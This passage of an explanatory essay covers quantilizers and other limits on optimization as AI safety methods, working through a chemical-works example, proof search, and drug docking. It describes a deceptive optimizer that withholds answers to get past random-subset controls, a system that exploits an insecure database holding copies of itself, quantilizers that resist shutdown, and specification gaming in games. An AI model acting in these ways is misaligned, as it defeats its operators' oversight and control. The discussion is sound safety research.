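As Carey (2019) explains in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, Taylor also proved that no other way of choosing has a better worst case than the best quantilizer when all designers know about harm is that it is never negative and averages at most k under the base distribution.

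To see why, suppose r is the largest factor by which another strategy increases any option's probability. In the worst case, all the harm comes from the option with that increase, so the strategy causes r times the base harm. A quantilizer with q = 1/r has the same worst-case harm, and it scores at least as well because it puts as much probability on the highest-scoring options as a factor of r allows.

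An option that the base distribution never produces is worse still, because nothing limits its harm. Carey points out that this affects methods that add an imitation score to a task score and then pick the single best option. If output can be any number of tonnes, including fractions, each exact figure has a base probability of zero, so a planner that always picks one figure has no guaranteed limit on its harm.

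A commenter on *Explained simply*, an introduction to quantilizers, calls the optimality theorem the important part of Taylor's work. The general idea of staying near a safe policy is less distinctive, because developers who train language models on human feedback already penalize KL divergence from a base model.

The guarantee also depends on which way the score can be wrong. Carey compares three cases:

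- If the score can overrate an option without limit but underrate it only by a limited amount, a quantilizer has the best guarantee.
- If it can underrate without limit but overrate only by a limited amount, either maximizing the score or imitating the base is best.
- If it can be wrong without limit in both directions, only imitation has a guarantee.

In the third case, the managers' plans could look safe on average because large hidden benefits in low-output plans offset disasters in high-output ones. A quantilizer that draws only high-output plans would get the disasters without those benefits. Hidden pollution at the chemical works fits the first case, since a plan's tonnage can overstate its value by any amount if the plan poisons the river.

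### Quantilizing within the certified set

A quantilizer can use the certified part of a base distribution as its base. Suppose the verifier certifies 5% of the managers' plans. One plan in a million does a subtle harm that the specification doesn't cover, and all of these harmful plans pass. The planner discards the uncertified plans, ranks the rest by output and draws at random from the top 1%. For every plan x,

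probability of choosing x ≤ base probability of x / (0.05 × 0.01) = 2,000 × base probability of x.

The chance of the subtle harm is therefore at most 2,000 in a million, or 0.2%. A maximizer selecting from the same certified set could choose a harmful plan every time.

The bound holds regardless of why the harmful plans passed, whether the specification permits the harm, the world model is wrong, or the model omits a variable that causes the harm. Carey mentions that Mishra and colleagues independently arrived at quantilization as a way of planning in a learned world model, where the scores are predictions.

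Certification raises this bound by a factor of 20. Without a verifier, a 1% quantilizer would have a ceiling of 0.01%, but its top 1% would probably be plans that break the limit on substance A. Engineers can keep both the verifier and the 0.01% ceiling by setting q to 20%, because 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01.

If the specification is very strict, certification alone can use up the whole allowance, and no choice of q can restore it. Engineers can't avoid this by quantilizing first and certifying afterwards, because the top 1% of all plans might include no certified plans.

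### Repeated choices

The 0.2% bound applies to one draw. If the planner draws a new plan every month, and each draw has an independent 0.2% chance of harm, the chance of at least one harmful plan in ten years is about 21%. If managers chose their own plans, the chance over the same period would be about 0.012%.

Harms that require several steps are a bigger problem. Suppose managers skip cleaning a filter in one month out of ten, which slightly raises output, and the filter fails if nobody cleans it for ten months in a row. If managers decide independently each month, they skip all ten cleanings in one ten-month period out of ten billion. A 10% quantilizer that chooses each month separately can skip the cleaning every time, because it can make each month's choice up to ten times as likely. Over ten months, those factors multiply to ten billion.

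Engineers can instead have the quantilizer draw a complete ten-month plan. Any sequence then becomes at most ten times as likely, and the filter's chance of failing is at most one in a billion. But the planner can no longer raise every month's output as far above the managers' usual level.

*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of decisions. Its policy can base each action on the current state alone, and an algorithm can compute the policy in polynomial time, so quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. But the method assumes that the damage from one decision doesn't depend on earlier decisions. That assumption fails for both the filter and the mud on the riverbed, because one month's choice changes how much damage the next one does.

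### Random subsets for an untrusted optimizer

A quantilizer protects people only if the system really draws at random. *How to safely use an optimizer* proposes a method for using a powerful optimizer that might secretly pursue another goal. Before asking for an answer, people randomly rule out almost all possible outputs. The optimizer must then find an acceptable output among the rest.

They do this with a random hash function, a short formula that assigns every output to one of m groups. The optimizer may answer only from one group, and anyone can check an answer by computing its hash. If g outputs are acceptable and d of those are dangerous, then

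chance that any dangerous output remains ≤ d/m

chance that no acceptable output remains ≤ m/g.

Both chances are small if m is much larger than d and much smaller than g. Suppose a trillion detailed production plans are certified and productive enough, and 20 million of them (one in 50,000) do a subtle harm. With m at ten billion, about 100 of the trillion remain. The chance that a harmful plan remains is at most 0.2%, and the chance that none of the trillion remains is at most 1%.

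This is the same 0.2% as for the quantilizer, because choosing among about 100 random survivors allows about as much selection as drawing from the top 1%. But the random subset gives this protection even if the optimizer picks the worst survivor. If m is about as large as g, roughly one acceptable output remains, and the method approximates a quantilizer with a uniform base. Using a different base distribution requires weighting the outputs.

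Somebody has to choose m without knowing d. According to the post, it isn't clear how to do this in practice, but the range of workable values probably spans many orders of magnitude. If the optimizer returns nothing, people may be tempted to lower m and try again. A deceptive optimizer could exploit this by withholding acceptable answers until a dangerous one becomes available. The post suggests comparing several optimizers, although they might all adopt the same strategy.

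A commenter objected that most dangerous outputs are not rare. Suppose a system plans a cancer research project and leaves the default password on a database that holds copies of the system itself. Outsiders could steal the copies and remove their safety training. No one needs to optimize for this result, because insecure plans are far more common than secure ones. The post's author replied that removing the deliberate adversary is still very useful, and that people can defend against ordinary security mistakes, for instance by running the plan on a different machine from the optimizer.

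The commenter then argued that a hostile system might need only one bit of influence, such as the choice between two databases, one of which people often leave insecure. Another participant replied that when two acceptable plans remain, the optimizer can only choose between two random plans and can't change a detail it picks. That is correct, but it doesn't help much with common flaws. If half of all acceptable plans use the insecure database, there is a 75% chance that at least one of two randomly selected plans does.

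### Aiming for a range

An aspiration-based agent tries to bring about results within a chosen range instead of maximizing a score. Quantilizers still rank their options by a utility function that stands in for what people want, while *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes a project that tries to avoid such functions altogether.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer, Heitzig et al., 2024) gives an algorithm for such an agent. Users state which combinations of results are acceptable on average. For example, they could ask for a total of ten apples and oranges at no more than one euro each. The agent has a complete model of a finite environment and calculates which average results it can achieve from each state. After every step, it updates the target for the remaining steps so that the overall aspiration stays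 within reach.

At the chemical works, the aspiration could be an expected total of 1,800 tonnes over 30 days. If the agent produces 90 tonnes on the first day, it aims for 1,710 over the other 29. It can choose many daily outputs freely, as long as the total remains possible. When a freely chosen action would move the expected total too far in one direction, the agent sometimes takes another action that moves it the other way.

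Dima and colleagues prove that their agent fulfils any aspiration that is possible in the model. They suggest choosing at random among adequate actions, because a random action is unlikely to be special in a harmful way. They also suggest favouring actions that are close to a default policy, or that avoid states from which a malfunction could make the future very unpredictable. To avoid maximizing these criteria, the agent would choose actions that score better on them with higher probability, rather than always choosing the best one.

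The proof covers only averages, so an agent that aims for 60 tonnes a day could produce 100 tonnes with 60% probability and nothing otherwise, and the young fish would often die. Users can ask for low variance, or include the probabilities of particular events in the aspiration, such as at most a 1% chance of breaking the river limit. But the aspiration can include only events in the model. Without a trusted base distribution, the agent also has no equivalent of the quantilizer's bound on unknown harm.

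Dalrymple's objective against lock-in, described earlier, uses a related idea. It starts with the futures that might happen anyway, keeps those in which the goal is met, and favours a plan whose results are as similar to them as possible:

minimize D(outcomes under the plan, outcomes given that the goal is met).

Here D measures how far the first distribution diverges from the second. Suppose the goal is to make 60 tonnes a day within the river limit. If upstream farms close in only 1% of the futures that meet this goal, a plan that is certain to close them has a KL divergence of at least ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. A plan that leaves the farms alone can have a lower divergence.

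If a plan matched them exactly, no future would become more than 1/p times as likely, where p is the original chance of meeting the goal. If p were 5%, the limit would be 20, as it is for certification. In practice, a plan may not match exactly, and the KL divergence can be small even when a rare disaster becomes much more likely. The objective also compares predicted outcomes, so it can't penalize pollution by substance B if the model omits it. A quantilizer that draws from real managers' plans limits that harm, even though nobody has modelled it.

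### Do quantilizers work in experiments?

Carey tested quantilizers in three games where the score differed from the true goal. Five versions of each quantilizer learned by imitating the highest-scoring human demonstrations. Carey compared them with agents that imitated all the demonstrations and with agents that maximized the score through reinforcement learning.

| Game | What the score rewarded | What the maximizer did | Human demonstrations |
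|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Being far to the right | Stayed on a hill instead of going to the finish | 901 |
| Hopper | Leaning forward | Leaned forward and fell over | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | Points in the game | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

In all three games, the maximizers got high scores but did badly on the true goal, and the quantilizers did better on it. The quantilizers beat plain imitation only in Hopper, although the paper's abstract claims that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 1% clearly beat the imitator, while those with larger values of q did little better than it. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator.

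Of the three games, only Video Pinball met the conditions for the theoretical guarantee, yet quantilization worked best in Hopper. Carey notes that the trained agents only approximated quantilizers. A shortage of examples may have contributed, because the top 1% of demonstrations was about 38 runs in Hopper but only nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball. The experiments also measured typical performance, but the guarantee matters most for rare disasters, which five trained agents would be unlikely to reveal.

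In 2017, Tom Everitt and colleagues analysed quantilization for agents that make many decisions in an ergodic environment, which roughly means that the agent can always get back to any state. The analysis therefore doesn't cover irreversible harm, such as permanently poisoning a river.

It is also unclear how to build a quantilizer from a modern AI system. A reply in a discussion published by Forethought, a research organization, calls training a quantilizer an open problem. Developers can approximate one by sampling answers from a base model and picking one of the best at random, but this works only if the base model often produces useful answers.

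### Can anyone supply a trusted base?

Alex Turner and Prasad Tadepalli argue that quantilizers still tend to seek power, because for most goals, more of the good outcomes are available to a system that keeps its options open. Suppose a system can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and bring about any of three others. Its base distribution gives all four the same probability, and its goal ranks them in a random order. A 50% quantilizer picks at random from the top two. In half of the possible rankings, being switched off isn't in the top two, so the system always stays on. In the other half, it is as likely to be switched off as to stay on.

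This doesn't contradict Taylor's bound, because the base distribution in the example already has a 75% chance of staying on. If the base came from operators who kept a machine running against instructions once in 10,000 times, a 10% quantilizer would do so at most once in 1,000. The argument is a good reason not to treat all outcomes as equally likely, but it leaves open whether a better base exists.

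The obvious source, records of human decisions, can't establish that a harm is rare enough. To be 95% confident that fewer than one plan in a million is harmful, engineers would need about three million plans, none of them harmful. If 100 works each made one plan a month, collecting that many would take 2,500 years. Even then, somebody would have to notice any harm, and the harms in question are those that the specification's writers overlooked.

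Developers could train a model to imitate the plans they have, then generate as many new ones as they like. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell argued in 2024 that keeping a planner close to such an imitator can fail to make it safe. In an unfamiliar situation, the imitator's predictions of what people would do can be uncertain, so it may give some probability to actions that no person would take. Suppose a flood reaches the works and the imitator gives a 1-in-1,000 probability to releasing all the stored waste, although no manager would do it. If certification and quantilizing together let the planner make an action up to 2,000 times as likely as the imitator does, the planner could release the waste every time.

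An imitator that deferred to a manager whenever it was unsure would avoid this failure. But it would defer most often in new situations, where an unsupervised planner would be most useful. It would also have to detect its own uncertainty reliably, because a confident mistake would enter the base distribution.

Even a perfect imitator reproduces the mistakes that managers commonly make. If a tenth of their certified plans harm the river in a way nobody has noticed, a 10% quantilizer could choose a harmful plan every time. Once engineers know about such a harm, they can remove it from the base distribution by ruling it out in the specification or by changing how managers plan.

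## What does weaker optimization cost where near-optimal solutions are needed?

Weaker optimization does nearly as well as stronger optimization where success is common, because a few random tries will find a good output. A system has to search hard where success is rare, or it will almost always fail, but a hard search can also make a rare harm likely.

### Successes and hidden harms

Let g be the share of outputs in the base distribution that succeed at a task, and h the share that do a subtle harm nobody checks for. A system that draws at random from the successful outputs makes each of them 1/g times as likely as before, so

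chance of harm ≤ h/g.

A system that always succeeds must make at least one successful output at least 1/g times as likely as it is in the base distribution, because the combined probability of the successful outputs rises from g to 1. If engineers instead prevent any output from becoming more than k times as likely, the system does harm at most kh of the time, where h is the probability of harm in the base distribution, but it also succeeds at most kg of the time.

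If one base plan in a million is harmful and the operators of the chemical works accept a 0.1% chance of harm per plan, they can allow k = 1,000.

| Share of base plans that succeed | Selection needed to succeed every time | Limit on harm if it does (h/g) | Highest chance of success with k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1 bit | 0.0002% | 100% |
| 1% | 6.6 bits | 0.01% | 100% |
| One in a million | 19.9 bits | 100% | 0.1% |
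| One in a billion | 29.9 bits | None | 0.0001% |

When 1% of plans succeed, the planner needs about 100 draws to find one, and the limit on harm is well within what the operators accept. When only one plan in a billion succeeds, the limit, h/g, is 1,000, which rules out nothing. To restore the limit of 0.01%, harmful plans would have to be rarer than one in ten trillion, and engineers would need about 30 trillion harmless samples to be confident of that.

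Harm may still be unlikely when the bound is empty. Its actual chance is the share of successful plans that are harmful. If the harm is unrelated to success, that share is still one in a million, however rare success is. But if the harm helps plans succeed, as switching off the filters helped the planner raise output, most successful plans may be harmful. Engineers can't tell which case applies by studying ordinary plans, because a million of them would probably not include a single success.

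Weak selection doesn't help when the bad output is easier to find than the good one. In Tan's cowbell task, returning 0 took less work than packing the cowbells, so a system that stopped at the first verified program would probably have produced one that returned 0.

### How hard do real searches work?

Theorem provers based on language models often write many complete candidate proofs of a statement and keep the first one that Lean accepts. According to Tan, Goedel-Prover tried up to 25,600 candidates on its hardest problems. If these were independent draws, one success in 25,600 would represent about 14.6 bits of selection.

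*Goedel-Prover* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports how much the extra attempts helped on miniF2F, a benchmark with 244 test problems from school exercises and mathematics competitions.

| Attempts per problem | Bits | Solved by Goedel-Prover | Solved by DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, an earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 5.0 | 57.6% | 50.0% |
| 3,200 | 11.6 | 62.7% | 54.9% |
| 25,600 | 14.6 | 64.7% | 58.5% |

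If Goedel-Prover had stopped at 32 attempts, it would have solved about 17 fewer of the 244 problems and used less than 1% of the attempts. That loss is small on average, but the weaker search is useless to somebody who needs a proof of one of those 17.

In drug design, docking programs predict and score how well a molecule fits into a protein. In *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP*, Mailhot, Holland and colleagues (2026) searched 13.2 billion molecules that a supplier can make to order for inhibitors of AmpC β-lactamase, a bacterial enzyme that breaks down antibiotics. They chose candidates from the top 1 in 250,000, or about 18 bits of selection. Of the 241 they had made and tested, 106 inhibited the enzyme at least weakly.

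They had reason not to select harder, because in earlier searches the share of molecules that worked peaked at around the top 1 in 100,000. Beyond the top 1 in a million, molecules began to appear that scored well only because the docking program had made a mistake. Larger libraries make this worse. Suppose one molecule in ten million gets an absurdly good score by error. A library of ten million contains about one such molecule, but a library of 13.2 billion contains about 1,300, enough to fill the entire top 1,000.

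Searching less gave only modestly worse results. An earlier search for AmpC inhibitors had covered 1.7 billion molecules, about 3 bits less search. Mailhot and colleagues compared 187 tested molecules from each search and found 27 inhibitors above a set strength from the larger library and 11 from the smaller one. The best inhibitor from the larger library was almost four times as potent as the best from the smaller one. However, the earlier search had also found a molecule about half as potent as the new best one. The comparison excluded it because its docking score ranked only 391st among the molecules tested.

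Ending the new search early lost even less. The search, ChemSTEP, docks a random sample and then looks for molecules that resemble the best ones. It found half of the top-scoring molecules after docking 0.03% of the library, and on average it found the most potent inhibitor at about the same point. Molecules found early were at least as likely to work as those from the full search. The result covers one enzyme that the researchers know unusually well, and they don't know how far it generalizes.

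Chemists can also start with a mediocre molecule and improve it. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* (Rachman, Iliopoulos-Tsoutsouvas and colleagues, 2026) reports results from both searching a larger library and improving a weak molecule for CB2, a receptor involved in pain and inflammation. Docking 2.6 billion molecules instead of 7 million, about 8.5 bits more, led to a best molecule that bound at least 14 times as strongly. When chemists modified a weak molecule from the small library and measured the results, the eight best variants bound 10 to 140 times as strongly as the original.

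The comparison is imperfect because the researchers tested only 34 molecules from the small library and 290 from the large one, and they drew on a catalogue of over a billion molecules for the modifications. But modifying a molecule and measuring its binding has an advantage over more docking, because errors in the docking score can't affect the measurement.

### Where is full-strength search safe?

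If a mathematician has stated a theorem correctly and only wants to know whether it is true, any valid proof is enough. A prover can try a trillion candidate proofs without increasing the chance that the theorem is false, as long as it can't exploit a bug in the checker. The h/g limit hardly matters here, because the specification covers nearly everything the mathematician wants.

But getting the statement right can take a lot of work. Lin and colleagues first counted eight solved problems from the Putnam competition for university students, then dropped one because its formal statement was wrong. Tan describes a project to formalize a result by the mathematician Peter Scholze, where a team of experts needed a month just to state the key theorem in Lean.

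Verified software is harder, because someone has to write a specification for each program. Tan cites a test in which OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, wrote correct specifications for 52.3% of 189 programming tasks in Lean. Newer models probably do better, but a full-strength search against specifications of that quality would often produce a program that provably meets its specification and still does the wrong thing.

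A docking score leaves out far more. Rachman and colleagues found that their first scoring model couldn't distinguish molecules that bind only to CB2 from those that also bind to CB1, a similar receptor that acts mainly in the brain. Adjusting the model to favour certain chemical interactions helped. No docking score covers what a molecule does in the rest of the body, so a score alone isn't enough to choose a medicine. Chemists can still search billions of molecules fairly safely because laboratory, animal and clinical tests come before general use.

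An economic plan's specification is incomplete in the same way, but the plan can't be tested in a laboratory. A government can run a pilot in one town, but the effects of a national plan on prices, jobs and politics appear only after it begins. Full-strength search is most dangerous in cases like this, where the specification omits a lot and no realistic test is possible before the solution is put into use.

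### Google DeepMind's judgement

Google DeepMind's review of safety methods, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), considers satisficers and quantilizers as ways to prevent specification gaming that nobody can detect. The case for them rests on an intuition that gaming takes more optimization to discover than the intended behaviour does or, in the terms used above, that g is much larger than h.

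The review rejects weaker optimization as a general solution. It argues that the approach restricts all of an agent's planning and execution, which would significantly reduce performance, and concludes that "we do not expect it will be a cost-effective safety mitigation".

The review gives no measurements to support this forecast. According to the review, most methods of limiting optimization, apart from the short-horizon training in MONA, have not been tested in frontier systems, and more experiments are needed to find out whether they "can be made competitive". The argument also concerns limits on everything an agent does. Limiting optimization only in the part of a task with an incomplete specification would reduce performance less.

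The size of the loss also depends on how performance is measured. A weaker search always scores lower, but the highest scores may be wrong, as they were for the docked molecules. In Carey's three games, the maximizers scored high but did worse than the quantilizers on the true goal.

### When is good enough really enough?

The best argument for weaker optimization is that returns diminish quickly. Suppose the quality of base outputs is normally distributed. The top tenth are then on average 1.75 standard deviations better than a typical output, the top hundredth 2.67, and the top millionth 4.95. Moving from the top tenth to the top millionth loosens the limit on harm by a factor of 100,000 but less than triples the gain in quality.

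For many tasks, that gain isn't even useful. A delivery due by Friday is no better if it arrives on Tuesday, and a bridge that can carry twice its heaviest expected load may not need to be stronger. For such tasks, operators can set a threshold that a large share of base outputs meets and draw at random from the outputs that meet it.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* makes a similar argument about autonomy. It suggests building AI systems that carry out well-defined tasks with limited resources, which it says arguably gives up little value because problems such as curing diseases need expertise much more than full autonomy. But a system with little autonomy can still optimize very hard. For example, the planner at the chemical works supplies only one number a month, but it picks the highest one the proof allows.

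Weak optimization is a poor fit for tasks where only an exceptional answer has any value. A nearly valid proof does not establish its theorem, and a drug candidate that binds too weakly may be useless as a medicine. The same is true of contests. When a contract goes to the lowest bidder, a bid that is 2% too high earns nothing.

### Competitive pressure

Operators can always get a little more out of a quantilizer by making it select more strongly for high-scoring actions. *Embedded Agency* warns that turning up this setting seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly with no earlier sign of trouble.

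Suppose 100 competing chemical works each use a quantilizer to choose a plan every month. The base plans' outputs are spread evenly from 0 to 100 tonnes a day, and one plan in a million is harmful.

| Top fraction each works draws from | Average output, tonnes a day | Harmful plans per year across all works, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95 | 0.012 (one in 83 years) |
| 1% | 99.5 | 0.12 (one in 8 years) |
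| 0.1% | 99.95 | 1.2 |

A works that moves from 10% to 1% gains 4.5 tonnes a day, which its owners see in the next month's accounts. Its competitors then have a reason to do the same. Several years could pass without a harmful plan, and the owners might take that as evidence that the change was safe. The next step gains less than half a tonne a day and could lead to a harmful plan every year.

This can happen without anyone being reckless. Each works adds only a hundredth of the total risk, and if its plans poison the river, people downstream suffer most of the harm. A common limit on selection would remove the advantage of going further. But a finished plan doesn't show how hard the planner searched, so a regulator would have to inspect the planning systems or run the random draw itself.

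The limit on optimization can also disappear when one AI system builds another. *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer has no particular reason to make its successors quantilizers. If a quantilizing planner writes a better planner, the new one may be a maximizer.

### Starting from a better base

When good outputs are more common in the base distribution, a system needs less selection to find one. Provers have improved largely in this way. With 32 attempts per problem, Goedel-Prover solved more of miniF2F than its predecessor did with 3,200. *Gödel's Poetry* (2025) reports that Goedel-Prover-V2, a successor of about the same size, solved 84.6% with 32 attempts, or 5 bits of selection. The first version solved 64.7% with 25,600 attempts, or 14.6 bits.

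The h/g limit depends on how the base was improved. Lin and colleagues trained Goedel-Prover over eight rounds. In each round, the current model wrote proofs, Lean checked them, and one randomly chosen valid proof per statement was added to the training data for the next round. This works well for theorems, but if engineers trained a planner this way against an incomplete specification, both good and harmful plans that pass would become more common. Suppose training made every plan that passes ten million times as likely. The chance of success would rise from one in a billion to one in 100, but the chance of a harm would also rise, from one in ten trillion to one in a million, and h/g would stay at 0.01%. The selection would happen during training instead of during the search, and it is easier to overlook there.

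A better base distribution reduces the danger only if it favours good outputs over harmful ones that also pass verification. A distribution built from the plans of experienced people who know how to avoid the harm could do this, but the verifier can't, because it accepts both kinds of output.

### Splitting the task

Suppose a task has three parts, and a random attempt at each part succeeds once in 1,000 tries. A random attempt at all three succeeds once in a billion tries. If a checker can judge each part separately, the system needs about 3,000 tries.

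Provers now use this method extensively. *Goedel-Architect* (2026) describes a system that drafts a blueprint of smaller statements, then proves them and revises the blueprint when it gets stuck. In a single run per problem, it solved 75.6% of PutnamBench, a set of Putnam competition problems, while the earlier system Hilbert reached 70.0% with up to 1,840 attempts. These counts aren't directly comparable, because a single run can include many revisions. In verified programming, Tan combined splitting with a program that repairs failed proofs, which raised one unchanged model's pass rate on a small pilot set from 46.2% to 69.2%.

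Splitting takes far less computing, but it doesn't reduce the selection on the whole output. As with the monthly filter cleanings, the factors multiply, so a particular combination of three parts can become a billion times as likely. Splitting does improve the limit on harms that a single part can cause. If one attempt in a million at each part is harmful by itself, the chance that any of the three does harm is at most 0.3%, whereas a search over complete attempts has no useful limit. Splitting offers no protection against harms that arise only when the parts are combined. This matters for plans, since a pump and a valve that are each safe alone can flood a building together. It isn't a problem for proofs because true lemmas can't combine into a false theorem.

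### Searching hard only where the specification is complete

Engineers can also optimize some parts of a job more strongly than others. At the chemical works, the planner could draw a production plan at random from the top tenth of the managers' certified plans. Other programs could then search at full strength for a faster version of the control software, as long as they prove it behaves exactly like the original, including in its timing.

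Proof search can also run at full strength, and stronger proof search can even reduce the selection on plans. Suppose the verifier certifies only 5% of the managers' plans because it can't find proofs for many others that also meet the specification. Certification then makes each accepted plan 20 times as likely to be drawn. If a better prover raises the share to 20%, that factor falls to 5. The works can then draw from the top tenth of certified plans with hidden harm limited to 50 times the base level instead of 200.

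Engineers have to be right about which parts have a complete specification. For example, control software that is faster but otherwise identical might let the works run its pumps at an untried speed, and the hum would then keep the neighbours awake even though the proof about the software was still correct. Engineers therefore need to check how an improvement to a part will change the behaviour of the rest of the system before they let a program optimize that part at full strength.
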